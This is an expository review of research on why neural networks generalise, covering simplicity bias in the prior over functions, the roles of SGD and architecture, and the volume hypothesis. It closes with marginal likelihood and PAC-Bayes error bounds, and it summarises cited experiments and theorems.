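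Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, give another exception. In a network with five Boolean inputs, 10^8 random draws never produced the function whose string is 1001 repeated eight times. The upper bound allows such exceptions. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020), outputs with probabilities far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so these outputs together have little probability.

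### Weakening the bias on purpose

These results do not show whether the simplicity bias causes good generalisation or merely accompanies it. ReLU networks keep the bias at almost any weight scale, so researchers could not easily remove it to see whether predictions got worse. In the published version of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by using tanh units and varying the standard deviation σ_w of the Gaussian weights from 1 to 8. Their networks were fully connected, with seven Boolean inputs and ten layers of 40 units.

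Large weights push a deep tanh network into what physicists call the chaotic regime, where similar inputs become less alike from layer to layer. Mingard and colleagues showed in the 2023 version that, in the limit of infinite width, depth and weight scale, every output behaves like an independent coin toss, so the prior is uniform across functions. A ten-layer network with σ_w = 8 is partway to this limit.

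For each weight scale, Mingard and colleagues estimated P(f) from 10^8 random draws. At σ_w = 1 the prior resembled that of a ReLU network, and the preference for simple functions weakened as σ_w rose. They then chose a target function and trained the network on that function's outputs at 64 of the 128 input points, using a variant of SGD, until it got all 64 right. The other 64 points served as the test set. They repeated the training from 1,000 random starts.

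About 2 × 10^19 functions (2^64) fit the 64 training examples, and a learner that picks one uniformly at random gets half the test points wrong on average. On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ_w = 8. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both did poorly on very complex ones. The networks with σ_w = 1, which are strongly biased towards simple functions, usually learned functions simpler than the target, while those with σ_w = 8 usually learned more complex ones.

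This is better evidence than a correlation because the two sets of networks had the same architecture, number of weights, training data and training algorithm. The experimenters changed the prior, and generalisation changed in the direction they expected. The comparison is imperfect because σ_w also determines where training starts and so may affect the training algorithm directly. To address this, Mingard and colleagues combined the measured prior with the training data by Bayes' rule, without simulating any training. The resulting posterior closely predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions at both weight scales.

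The same pattern appeared with images. Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test error rose with weight scale and depth, both of which make a network more chaotic. When they corrupted a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, the strongly biased networks lost some of their advantage. These problems were too large for them to calculate the likelihoods as they had for the Boolean networks.

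### Counting functions by complexity

The network with σ_w = 8 still has a huge bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it gives the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. This is not enough, because complex functions are so numerous. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions, so about 2^K functions have complexity K. If the probability of each falls as 2^(−αK), their total probability is

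P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

When α = 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity has the same total probability. When α is smaller, the total grows exponentially with K. Complex functions then have most of the probability between them, even though each one is less probable than any simple function.

The table shows this for an idealised prior with complexities from 1 to 128, where the number of functions doubles at each step. For learning from 64 examples, the last column gives the highest complexity at which the target function has a higher prior probability than all the functions that match the labels by accident combined. A typical complex function matches 64 given labels with probability 2^(−64), so these accidental matches have a total prior probability of about 2^(−64).

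| α | Probability of the simplest function relative to the most complex | Prior share of complexities 1–32 | Prior share of complexities 97–128 | Most complex target that outweighs accidental matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^38 | 25% | 25% | 57 |
| 0.9 | 10^34 | 0.1% | 89% | 53 |
| 0.65 | 10^25 | under 0.001% | 99.96% | 27 |
| 0 | 1 | under 0.001% | over 99.99% | none |

The measured prior at σ_w = 1 was nearly flat across complexities, as in the first row. The estimate of 10^25 puts the network with σ_w = 8 close to the third row, so it should learn only the simplest targets from 64 examples.

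Mingard and colleagues conclude that complex functions become much harder to overcome when the bias is even slightly weaker than α = 1. This is true of the prior, but the effect on learning depends on the amount of data. At α = 0.9, complex functions hold most of the prior probability, but 64 examples rule out nearly all of them, and the range of target functions that can be learned hardly shrinks.

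Mingard and colleagues also tested whether merely having complex functions available harms a learner. Using 100 training points, they discarded every function above a chosen complexity and gradually raised the limit. Once the limit passed the complexity of the target, the uniform learner's errors grew steadily, while those of the network with σ_w = 1 barely changed. This is evidence for Wilson and Izmailov's view that wide support is safe when the prior over functions is suitable.

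Valle Pérez and colleagues use a similar count to argue that a preference for smooth functions is too weak when inputs have many dimensions. If the length-scale of an RBF kernel is half the width of the input space, ten dimensions contain about 2^10 = 1,024 nearly independent regions, and the kernel makes about 2^1,024 ways of labelling them roughly equally likely. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so this weakness may partly explain why Wilson and Izmailov's Gaussian process did so much worse than convolutional networks.

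### Are real targets simple?

A bias towards simple functions cannot help on every problem. In 1996 David Wolpert proved a no free lunch theorem, which states that all learners have the same accuracy on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible target. This holds for Boolean functions because, of the 2^64 targets that agree with a given set of 64 training labels, half assign 0 to any given unseen point and half assign 1. Any prediction for that point is therefore right for half of the targets.

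A network that beats chance on simple targets must therefore do worse than chance on others. Mingard and colleagues found that this can happen on the parity function. However, the average shortfall on each complex target can be tiny, because about half of all functions have the maximum complexity.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that real labels are compressible, so the uniform average has little to do with real problems. Almost all the targets in that average have incompressible labels, which no learner could predict. They prove that no classifier of limited size can fit random labels in a large dataset appreciably better than guessing does.

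To show this, Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress labels. If a network assigns probability p(y|x) to the correct label y for input x, a standard code can store that label in about −log₂ p(y|x) bits. The total size also includes a compressed copy of the network. Storing 50,000 labels from ten equally common classes without a model takes about 166,000 bits, so a smaller total means the labels have structure. They achieved substantial compression on CIFAR-10, on the similar CIFAR-100, and on most of the tabular datasets they tried.

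They also converted tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images with one pixel per column. Small convolutional networks trained on these images still predicted well, even though neighbouring pixels had no special connection. A bias that helps with both photographs and tabular data is presumably quite general.

This answer to the no free lunch theorem rests on observation, so it does not guarantee that the next dataset will be simple. A simple function can also be the wrong one. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023) argues that simple solutions to hard problems usually rely on superficial features, which work in the training setting but fail when conditions change. On this view, a learner should sometimes distrust simple solutions to hard problems.

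Whether a function is simple also depends on the encoding. If one lists the 128 input points in a scrambled order, the string for the function that copies its last input changes from 010101... to one that looks random. Mingard and colleagues respond that a scrambled order itself takes many bits to specify, so the numerical order gives a fairer measure. They also cite Sterkenburg's more basic objection that a suitable choice of universal computer can make any given string simple. The explanation therefore requires that the functions a network produces easily and the functions that occur in real problems are simple in the same description language. Different measures of complexity agree reasonably well for Boolean functions, but Mingard and colleagues knew of no such comparison for the standard image datasets.

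### Architectures with other biases

The chaotic tanh networks show that a simplicity bias is not universal. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined which components produce it. They gave networks random weights, evaluated each one on a grid of points, and measured the complexity of the result by the frequencies it contained, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compressed.

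| Lowers complexity | No effect | Raises complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar non-linearities | Width | Other non-linearities, such as tanh and sine |
| Small weights | Size of the biases | Large weights |
| Layer normalisation (rescaling each layer's values to a standard mean and variance) | | Depth |
| Residual connections (adding a layer's input to its output) | | Multiplying internal values together |

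The effects of depth and weight size depend on the activation function. Both raised complexity dramatically in tanh networks but not noticeably in plain ReLU networks. Engineers usually credit ReLUs, layer normalisation and residual connections with making training numerically easier. Teney and colleagues suggest that these components also succeed because they bias networks towards simple functions.

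The control experiment used a network whose weights directly set the strength of each frequency, so that random weights produce something like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but the network is practically useless because it has no bias towards any level of complexity. The experiments also showed that a bias towards higher complexity can help when the target is complex, as in modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of remainders). A suitable prior matches the task and need not favour the simplest functions.

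Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, contain components from both sides of the table. They use layer normalisation and residual connections, but their attention layers multiply internal values. Teney and colleagues found that transformers with random weights nevertheless produce sequences of low complexity. Goldblum and colleagues found the same with the language model GPT-2. They generated binary sequences of length 10 from randomly initialised copies and defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that repeats to produce it. The probability of a sequence fell exponentially with its complexity.

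The evidence for transformers is weaker because these experiments measure only the text that an untrained model generates, while the Boolean experiments measured the whole function from inputs to outputs. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the training algorithm adds to the initial preference for simplicity.

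## Does the prior or the training algorithm decide what a network learns?

P(f) was measured on networks with random weights, but the networks used in practice are trained. A bias in the prior can explain generalisation only if it survives training. The rival view is that the training algorithm mainly explains generalisation. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey of this research, uses the term "implicit bias" for the idea that gradient-based training tends to find solutions that generalise well, even though no term in the loss rewards them.

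### The case for the algorithm

The clearest theoretical case is a linear classifier. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied linear classifiers trained with the cross-entropy loss (logistic regression) on data that a linear boundary can separate perfectly. Many boundaries give zero training error on such data. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent, without a penalty on the weights, converges towards the boundary with the largest margin, the one farthest from the nearest training examples.

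Once every example is on the correct side of the boundary, the loss can keep falling only if the weights keep growing. As they grow, an example's pull on the weights shrinks exponentially with its distance from the boundary, so the nearest examples come to dominate the updates. Suppose a classifier has two weights and labels an input positive if it lies within 90° of the weight vector. The training data are two positive inputs of length one, at 60° and −60°. Every weight vector between −30° and 30° fits them, and the margin is largest at 0°. If the weight vector has length 10 and points to 20°, the input at −60° pulls on it about 300 times as strongly as the other input does, so training turns the vector back towards 0°.

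With a uniform prior over directions, guess and check would return any direction between −30° and 30° with equal probability. It would label a new input at 75° positive three times in four. Gradient descent returns 0°, so it would always label that input positive. Since the prior gives equal probability to every direction that fits, the preference for 0° comes entirely from the algorithm. This preference improves accuracy if the true direction is 0° but reduces it if the true direction is −20°.

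The direction converges very slowly, so it keeps changing long after the training error reaches zero. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why training beyond that point is useful. Their result extends to one layer of a deep network under restrictive conditions, but not to a deep network as a whole.

### Counting the functions that SGD finds

If SGD had a strong bias of its own, it should find different functions from those Bayes' rule predicts. Mingard and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by comparing P_SGD(f|D), the probability that training from a random start ends at the function f, with the posterior P(f|D).

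In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network to label handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as even or odd. The network was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs. They drew random starting weights, trained on 10,000 images until the network got all of them right, and recorded its labels for 100 test images. They counted each pattern of 100 labels as one function, giving about 10^30 possible functions. They repeated this between 10,000 and a million times, depending on the experiment, and estimated P_SGD(f|D) from how often each function appeared.

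Sampling random networks until one fit all 10,000 training images would take far too long, so they estimated the posterior with the matching neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). For squared-error loss, they sampled outputs for the 100 test images a million times from the NNGP's exact posterior and labelled each image by the sign of its output. For cross-entropy loss, they needed a further approximation, which made the estimates less accurate.

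The table gives the results for squared-error loss. For the last column, Mingard and colleagues randomised a fifth of the training labels and used 50 test images.

| | Correct labels | 20% of labels randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Average test error, SGD | 1.88% | 13.4% |
| Average test error, Bayesian estimate | 1.61% | 5.80% |
| Share of SGD's probability on functions that both methods found | 97.70% | 24.3% |
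| Share of Bayesian probability on those functions | 99.96% | 99.3% |

With correct labels, the two methods had 913 functions in common. The same few tens of functions held 90% of the probability under both methods. The two methods usually gave a function probabilities within a factor of ten of each other, although the average function that fits the training data has a probability of only 10^−30. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for clothing images, film reviews and radar data, for convolutional and recurrent networks, and for several variants of SGD. They conclude that the prior is the main source of inductive bias and that SGD behaves, to a first approximation, like a Bayesian sampler.

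They explain the agreement between SGD and the Bayesian posterior by the shape of the loss landscape. The posterior probability of a function f is proportional to the volume of weights that compute f and fit the data. The probability that SGD finds f, P_SGD(f|D), depends on the volume of starting points from which training reaches f. These two volumes need not match, but if the volume of weights varies over many orders of magnitude, training will probably reach the largest regions most often. Randomised labels weaken the posterior's bias, so other influences on training should matter more. In the experiment with these labels, SGD still found nearly all the functions with high posterior probability, but it also found many with low probability. This departure from the posterior hurt accuracy, with SGD making more than twice as many errors as the Bayesian estimate.

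The training settings had smaller effects. With cross-entropy loss and the optimiser Adam, the average error rose from 1.13% to 2.67% as the batch size grew from 32 to 512 images. Quadrupling the learning rate at batch size 512 reduced the error to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches reduced the error instead. Mingard and colleagues therefore treat why networks generalise at all and how to tune them as separate questions. They note that plain gradient descent generalises nearly as well as SGD, so the randomness of SGD cannot be the main reason networks generalise.

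The agreement is weaker evidence than the number of matching functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a whole pattern of errors is roughly the product of 100 separate probabilities, one for each image. The two methods will therefore agree on hundreds of functions if they agree on which few images are hard. A larger test set would make the comparison stricter, but doubling its size would roughly square the number of training runs needed.

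The posterior in these experiments is also for an infinitely wide network, which learns no features. The approximation is probably good for the prior of a network with 1,024 units per layer. But a model with fixed features predicts more than 98% of these binary labels correctly, so SGD had little room to do better. The experiments cannot rule out a larger role for SGD on tasks where learned features matter.

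### Guess and check

Guess and check samples from the posterior of the actual network, so it needs no wide-network approximation, but it can take a very large number of attempts. A function chosen uniformly at random matches 16 binary labels on average once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 labels once in about four billion. A biased prior can improve these odds, but the method is still practical only for very small training sets.

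In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022) argued for what they called the volume hypothesis, the claim that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume, as measured by prior probability. If the hypothesis is true, any method that fits the data without seeking bad solutions will probably generalise.

Chiang and colleagues trained versions of LeNet to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images using 2 to 32 examples. In guess and check, they drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until the network labelled every training example correctly. Bad solutions existed, because the same network could fit the training examples and misclassify all 10,000 test images. Yet guess and check was about as accurate as SGD and much more accurate than linear models. For larger training sets,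 they used searches that change the weights without gradients, and again found accuracy similar to SGD's. They acknowledged that these searches do not test the volume hypothesis directly.

The comparison with SGD depended on rescaling the networks' weights, sorting the networks by training loss, and comparing only those with similar losses. In the slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang acknowledges that SGD performs far better without this sorting, because guess and check mostly finds solutions with higher loss. But a lower rescaled loss means the examples lie further from the boundary, which is what Soudry and colleagues' theorem suggests gradient descent will produce. The sorting therefore removes one of the main ways SGD could help.

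Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that Chiang and colleagues had also started SGD from weights between −1 and 1, which are too large for this kind of network. A network with such large weights gives extreme scores, so as soon as it gets every training label right, its loss is close to zero, its gradients are tiny, and SGD almost stops. Peleg and Hein compared starting scales using 2,000 LeNet networks for each method and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

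| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, weights starting between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard smaller starting weights | 96.3% |

The scale of the weights makes no difference to guess and check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number does not change which class scores highest. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks found by guess and check, the networks' test accuracy nearly always rose, even though they already fitted the training data. In this experiment, solutions as good as SGD's must therefore fill only a small part of the volume of weights that fit the training data.

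Peleg and Hein then varied the size of three kinds of network, using at most 32 training examples from MNIST or 24 from CIFAR-10. With SGD, wider networks generalised better and had larger margins. Guess and check hardly improved as width increased, and the number of draws it needed to fit the data stayed about the same. The benefit of width in these experiments therefore came from SGD. Extra layers made guess and check worse and did not help SGD. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture.

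### Typical networks can beat trained ones

Physicists have reached the opposite conclusion by estimating the volume of good and bad solutions instead of drawing them one at a time. They call the logarithm of a volume its entropy. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Ge Zhang (2022) used networks with three or four hidden layers of six or eight units to separate two interlocking spirals, given 20 training points from each. Averaged over the volume of networks that fitted the data, test accuracy was 83% to 87%, compared with 71% to 78% for networks that Adam had trained to the same loss. The volume-averaged accuracy rose with depth and fell with width.

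In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used molecular dynamics, a technique for simulating atoms, to extend the approach to larger problems. They treated the weights as moving particles and the loss as their energy, and estimated how much volume corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the typical network generally performed better than one trained by SGD. The advantage was greater in narrower networks, and in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

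A related study, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, found a larger advantage in grokking, where a network memorises its training data first and generalises only much later. It compares gradient-based training to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass. The weights get stuck in a poor solution before reaching the larger region of good ones. Such cases show that the algorithm's bias can harm generalisation.

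### Why width and depth can have opposite effects

After experiments gave conflicting results, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, turned to a model they could analyse exactly. The task is to recover a hidden low-rank matrix from measurements, each a known weighted sum of its entries. In a matrix of rank one, for instance, every row is a multiple of the same row. The learner represents its guess as a product of weight matrices, W_d ⋯ W₂W₁, sometimes with a non-linearity between them. The number of matrices is the depth, and the size of the inner ones is the width. A good learner correctly predicts combinations of entries that the measurements leave undetermined.

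Their theorem on width is that guess and check falls to chance as the width grows, meaning it does no better than drawing one set of weights from the prior and ignoring the data. Each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, so by the central limit theorem the entries of a very wide model become independent Gaussians. A 5 × 5 matrix has 25 entries, so 15 measurements leave 10 independent combinations undetermined. If the entries are independent Gaussians, the prior is white noise, and the 15 measured values carry no information about the other 10.

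Gradient descent does not have this problem. An earlier theorem, which Alexander and colleagues restate, guarantees that it recovers the hidden matrix almost exactly in a two-layer linear model if the weights start very small and the measurements are suitable. When the weights start this small, the strongest patterns in the data grow first, which keeps the product of the two weight matrices close to low rank. Alexander and colleagues believe that the two results together give the first proven case in which guess and check generalises worse than gradient descent.

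Their theorem on depth gives the opposite result. As the number of matrices, d, grows, the probability that guess and check fails falls to zero at least as fast as 1/d. Multiplying by a random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and the differences compound over many multiplications. For 2 × 2 matrices with independent Gaussian entries, the ratio between the largest and smallest stretch roughly doubles with each matrix, so after ten it is about 1,000. The product is then close to a matrix of rank one, so if the hidden matrix also has rank one, nearly every draw from the prior already has the right form. A 5 × 5 matrix of rank one has only nine free numbers, which 15 suitable measurements can determine.

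In both theorems, the outcome depends on the prior over functions. Increasing width removes the prior's structure, while increasing depth gives it a structure that happens to match the target. The prior may also explain why depth hurt guess and check in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Lee and colleagues showed that very deep random ReLU networks barely distinguish between inputs. This makes their prior a poor match for a task with two classes.

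The theorems leave out important cases. The width theorem requires a non-linearity that treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically, which excludes ReLU. The depth theorem covers only linear networks and requires a target of rank one. However, Alexander and colleagues found the same trends in experiments with leaky ReLU, a variant that shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero.

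Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for ReLU networks. They consider a large network whose weights are uniformly random among those that fit the training data to a chosen precision. If a much smaller network can reproduce the true function, the large one's error rate on new inputs is at most about

(small width × small depth × large width × large depth) / n,

where n is the number of training examples and the formula omits constants and logarithms. One can build the small network inside the large one by choosing a few units in each layer and nearly disconnecting the rest. Only the weights around the chosen units then need particular values. The weights among the unused units, which are far more numerous, can take almost any value, and this freedom gives the good solutions a large volume.

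For a small network with 3 layers of 10 units inside a large one with 10 layers of 1,000 units, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. Madhow and Wang also prove a weaker bound for training data with some corrupted labels. The bound on the error still grows with the width, so it gives no guarantee for a very wide network with few examples. Like the experiments, this result suggests that the volume hypothesis depends on the amount of data.

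### Adding more data

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) propose that the experiments conflict because they used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein trained on at most 32 examples, while Yang and colleagues used much larger training sets. To study the range in between, Pakman and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on 30, 300 or 600 images from the ten classes of MNIST or of Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing. Every weight in these networks is either +1 or −1, apart from a few biases.

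The smallest of these networks has about 76,000 weights, and so about 2^76,000 possible settings. Pakman and colleagues estimated how many settings, g(A,Q), get A training images and Q test images right. They used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a random walk that corrects its own estimates:

1. Begin with the same estimate of g for every pair (A,Q), and a correction factor of e, about 2.7.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine, and compute the new pair (A′,Q′).
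3. Accept the change with probability g(A,Q)/g(A′,Q′), or with certainty if this ratio exceeds 1. Otherwise keep the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by the correction factor.
5. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace the correction factor by its square root and start counting visits again. Stop when the factor is almost exactly 1.

If the estimates were correct, the walk would spend equal time at every pair, because the acceptance rule exactly offsets the larger number of settings that produce the common pairs. When the walk visits a pair too often, that pair's estimate is too low, and the multiplication raises it. Several walks ran in parallel over overlapping ranges of accuracy, and the longest took 645 hours.

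Among settings that fit all the training images, the value of Q with the largest g is the accuracy of a typical network, the kind of network that guess and check would almost certainly find. The table shows by how many percentage points gradient-based training beat this accuracy. "GD" is gradient descent on the whole training set at once, and "SGD" uses small batches.

| Data and network | GD, 30 images | GD, 300 | GD, 600 | SGD, 30 images | SGD, 300 | SGD, 600 |
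|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

Every gap shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 300 images, and the accuracies of typical networks spanned a narrower range. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the algorithm's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. These results fit Mingard and colleagues' observation that SGD agreed more closely with the Bayesian posterior as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

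The trend is less clear after 300 images. Four of the 12 gaps in accuracy grew between 300 and 600 images, and all 12 were still between 5 and 14 points at 600. Gaps in accuracy also tend to shrink as both methods approach 100%, so a fall in the ratio of typical networks' errors to gradient descent's would be stronger evidence that typical networks are catching up. For the base network, this ratio rose on MNIST from 1.7 with 30 images to 2.2 with 600, but fell on Fashion-MNIST from 1.7 to 1.4.

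The number of examples cannot be the whole explanation either. Ge Zhang's typical networks beat trained ones after only 40 examples, although 40 points in a plane cover a task much more thoroughly than 40 images do. Networks with two-valued weights are also unusual, and gradient methods can train them only indirectly because a weight cannot move gradually from −1 to +1. Still, GD matched or beat SGD in most comparisons, which supports Mingard and colleagues' view that SGD's randomness is not what makes it generalise.

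The amount of training data also affects which solutions take up a large volume of parameter space. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) uses the volume hypothesis to explain why training on a small dataset never produces the better solutions that training on a large one does, even though they fit the small dataset too. Its explanation is that poorer solutions take up more volume when there are few examples to rule them out.

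### The volume around one trained network

Counting methods are far too slow for a network with millions of weights. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) instead estimate the prior probability of only the region around one trained network where networks behave almost identically to it. They call this probability the local volume.

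One way to estimate the volume of the region around a network's weights where its predictions barely change is to pick random directions in weight space and measure the distance r to the region's edge, where the predictions have changed by a fixed small amount. In a network with N weights, the volume is proportional to the average of r^N over all directions. Since N is huge, the few directions with unusually large r contribute almost all of the volume. With a million weights, a direction in which r is 1% larger counts about 10^4,300 times as much. A random sample nearly always misses the directions with the largest r, so averaging over the sample usually gives an estimate that is millions of orders of magnitude too small.

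To reduce this error, Scherlis and Belrose sample more often from directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly, then correct for the uneven sampling. They find these directions using Adam's record of past gradient sizes. They also weight each point by its density under the Gaussian distribution used to initialise the network, because some directions have no effect on the output and would make the unweighted volume infinite.

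"Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random" estimates that, for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the chance of randomly drawing a network that behaves similarly is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. This probability, called the local volume, fell during training, as expected if the network was learning a more complex function. The paper also compares two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with an extra loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. Both fitted their training data, but the second generalised worse and had a smaller local volume.

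This agrees with the volume hypothesis but does not establish it. The hypothesis is about the total volume of good and bad solutions, which depends on the number of regions of each kind as well as their sizes. A vast number of small bad regions could have more total volume than one large good one. Scherlis and Belrose also say they do not know how close their estimates are to the true values.

They also doubt that SGD samples exactly from the posterior. In a bowl-shaped region of the loss, training converges much faster along steep directions than along shallow ones, so the weights it reaches within the region do not follow the posterior. They prefer a weaker hypothesis, that the chance of ending up in a region is proportional to its prior volume. If so, an algorithm could fail to sample weights from the posterior within each region and still find functions with roughly their posterior probabilities.

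### What each side can still claim

Supporters of the prior can point to how well networks do without gradients. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, the typical base network fitted 600 examples without gradients and then classified 75% of MNIST test images correctly. Guessing gets 10% right and gradient descent reached 88.5%, so the prior alone supplied 83% of gradient descent's improvement over guessing. With 30 examples, it supplied only 38%.

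Those who credit the algorithm can reply that the remaining part is large and does not come from the prior. Properly tuned gradient training beat typical networks in all the image experiments by Peleg and Hein and by Pakman and colleagues, and Alexander and colleagues proved that it can succeed where the prior contributes nothing. The algorithm's bias also explains why extra width helped in Peleg and Hein's experiments. But this bias does not always help, as the spiral, grokking and random-label results show.

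Scherlis and Belrose suggest a more direct test for larger networks. It would compare the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour with the volume of weights that already produce that behaviour. If the two were proportional across many behaviours, the prior would determine what the network learns.

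## Can the marginal likelihood predict generalisation?

When the training labels contain no noise, the marginal likelihood P(D) is the fraction of weight space, weighted by the prior, that fits the training data. This is also the probability that a single draw of the weights from the prior fits the data, so guess and check needs 1/P(D) draws on average. If the prior over functions explains generalisation, P(D) should be larger on problems where a network predicts well. One could then estimate the test error from the training data alone.

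### The Occam effect

MacKay argued that comparing models by their marginal likelihood has a form of Occam's razor built in. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, trace the idea to Harold Jeffreys in 1939 and retell MacKay's illustration, in which a tree hides the middle of what looks like a single block but could be two blocks of equal height side by side.

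Suppose a block has one of ten heights, all equally likely. With one block, the two visible ends always match, so there are ten possible observations, each with probability 1/10. With two blocks, there are 100 combinations of heights, each with probability 1/100. If the ends match, the observation is ten times as probable under the one-block model. This difference arises without an added penalty for complexity, because the two-block model spreads the same total probability over more possible observations.

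For a model with a single weight, the effect takes a simple approximate form:

P(D) ≈ p(D|ŵ) × (width of the posterior / width of the prior).

The first factor is how well the best weight ŵ fits the data. The second, the Occam factor, is the share of the prior's range that remains plausible given the data. If the data narrow the weight from a range of 1 to a range of 0.01, the marginal likelihood is 100 times lower than the likelihood at ŵ. The University of Edinburgh lecture notes *Bayesian complexity control* give an example from regression. A sum of narrow bumps can match both smooth and rapidly oscillating data, but when the data are smooth it usually has a lower marginal likelihood than simpler models.

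The penalty depends on how widely the prior spreads over functions, and the number of weights matters only through its effect on that spread. In a well-known textbook result, the marginal likelihood favours a polynomial of intermediate degree over one of high degree. Wilson attributes this to a prior that gives every coefficient the same variance. If the variances shrink for higher powers, the marginal likelihood can favour an arbitrarily high degree.

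### What happens with random labels

Wilson and Izmailov found that randomising the CIFAR-10 labels lowered the marginal likelihood of both PreResNet-20 and their Gaussian process, even though each could fit fully random labels perfectly. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(D) for two other networks on three image datasets and found that it fell by many orders of magnitude as the share of corrupted labels rose.

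Some of this fall is unavoidable. With two classes, n images have 2^n possible labellings, whose probabilities sum to one, so the average labelling has probability 2^(−n) under any prior. Any model, neural network or not, that assigns the true labels a higher probability than this will assign a lower one to typical random labels. The informative quantity is how far P(D) for the true labels exceeds 2^(−n), because that excess leads to a guarantee about new data.

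### From marginal likelihood to an error bound

The guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which combines a prior with bounds that hold with high probability ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). The basic argument starts with a single function f that mislabels a share ε of all inputs. The probability that f fits n independent training examples is (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). Any one bad function is therefore unlikely to fit a large training set, but there are so many bad functions that some might fit by luck.

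The prior deals with this by giving each function its own allowance. Suppose one accepts a chance of δP(f) that f fits by luck. These chances add up to at most δ, because the prior probabilities sum to one. Setting e^(−εn) equal to δP(f) and solving for ε gives a result that David McAllester published in 1998. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits all the training data satisfies

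ε ≤ [ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / n.

Valle Pérez and colleagues use a related bound for a classifier that draws its function from the posterior, as guess and check does:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(D)) + ln(2n/δ)] / (n − 1).

Here ε is the error averaged over draws. P(D) replaces P(f), which usually makes the bound much tighter, because P(D) sums the probabilities of all the functions that fit the data.

For example, take 10,000 training examples with two classes, and δ = 0.05. The term ln(2n/δ) is only 12.9. If the prior gives the training labels a probability of e^(−1000), a geometric mean of about 0.90 per label, the right-hand side is 0.101 and the error is at most 9.6%. A uniform prior over labellings gives them a probability of 2^(−10,000), or about e^(−6931), and the bound is 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

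The bound rests on several assumptions:

- The training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the new inputs.
- The labels contain no noise, and the model can fit them.
- The prior does not depend on the training data.
- The classifier samples from the posterior.

To apply the bound to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that SGD samples almost uniformly from the weights that fit the data, an assumption that the experiments on guess and check support only in part. Valle Pérez and colleagues also replace the network with its infinite-width Gaussian process and approximate P(D) for that process.

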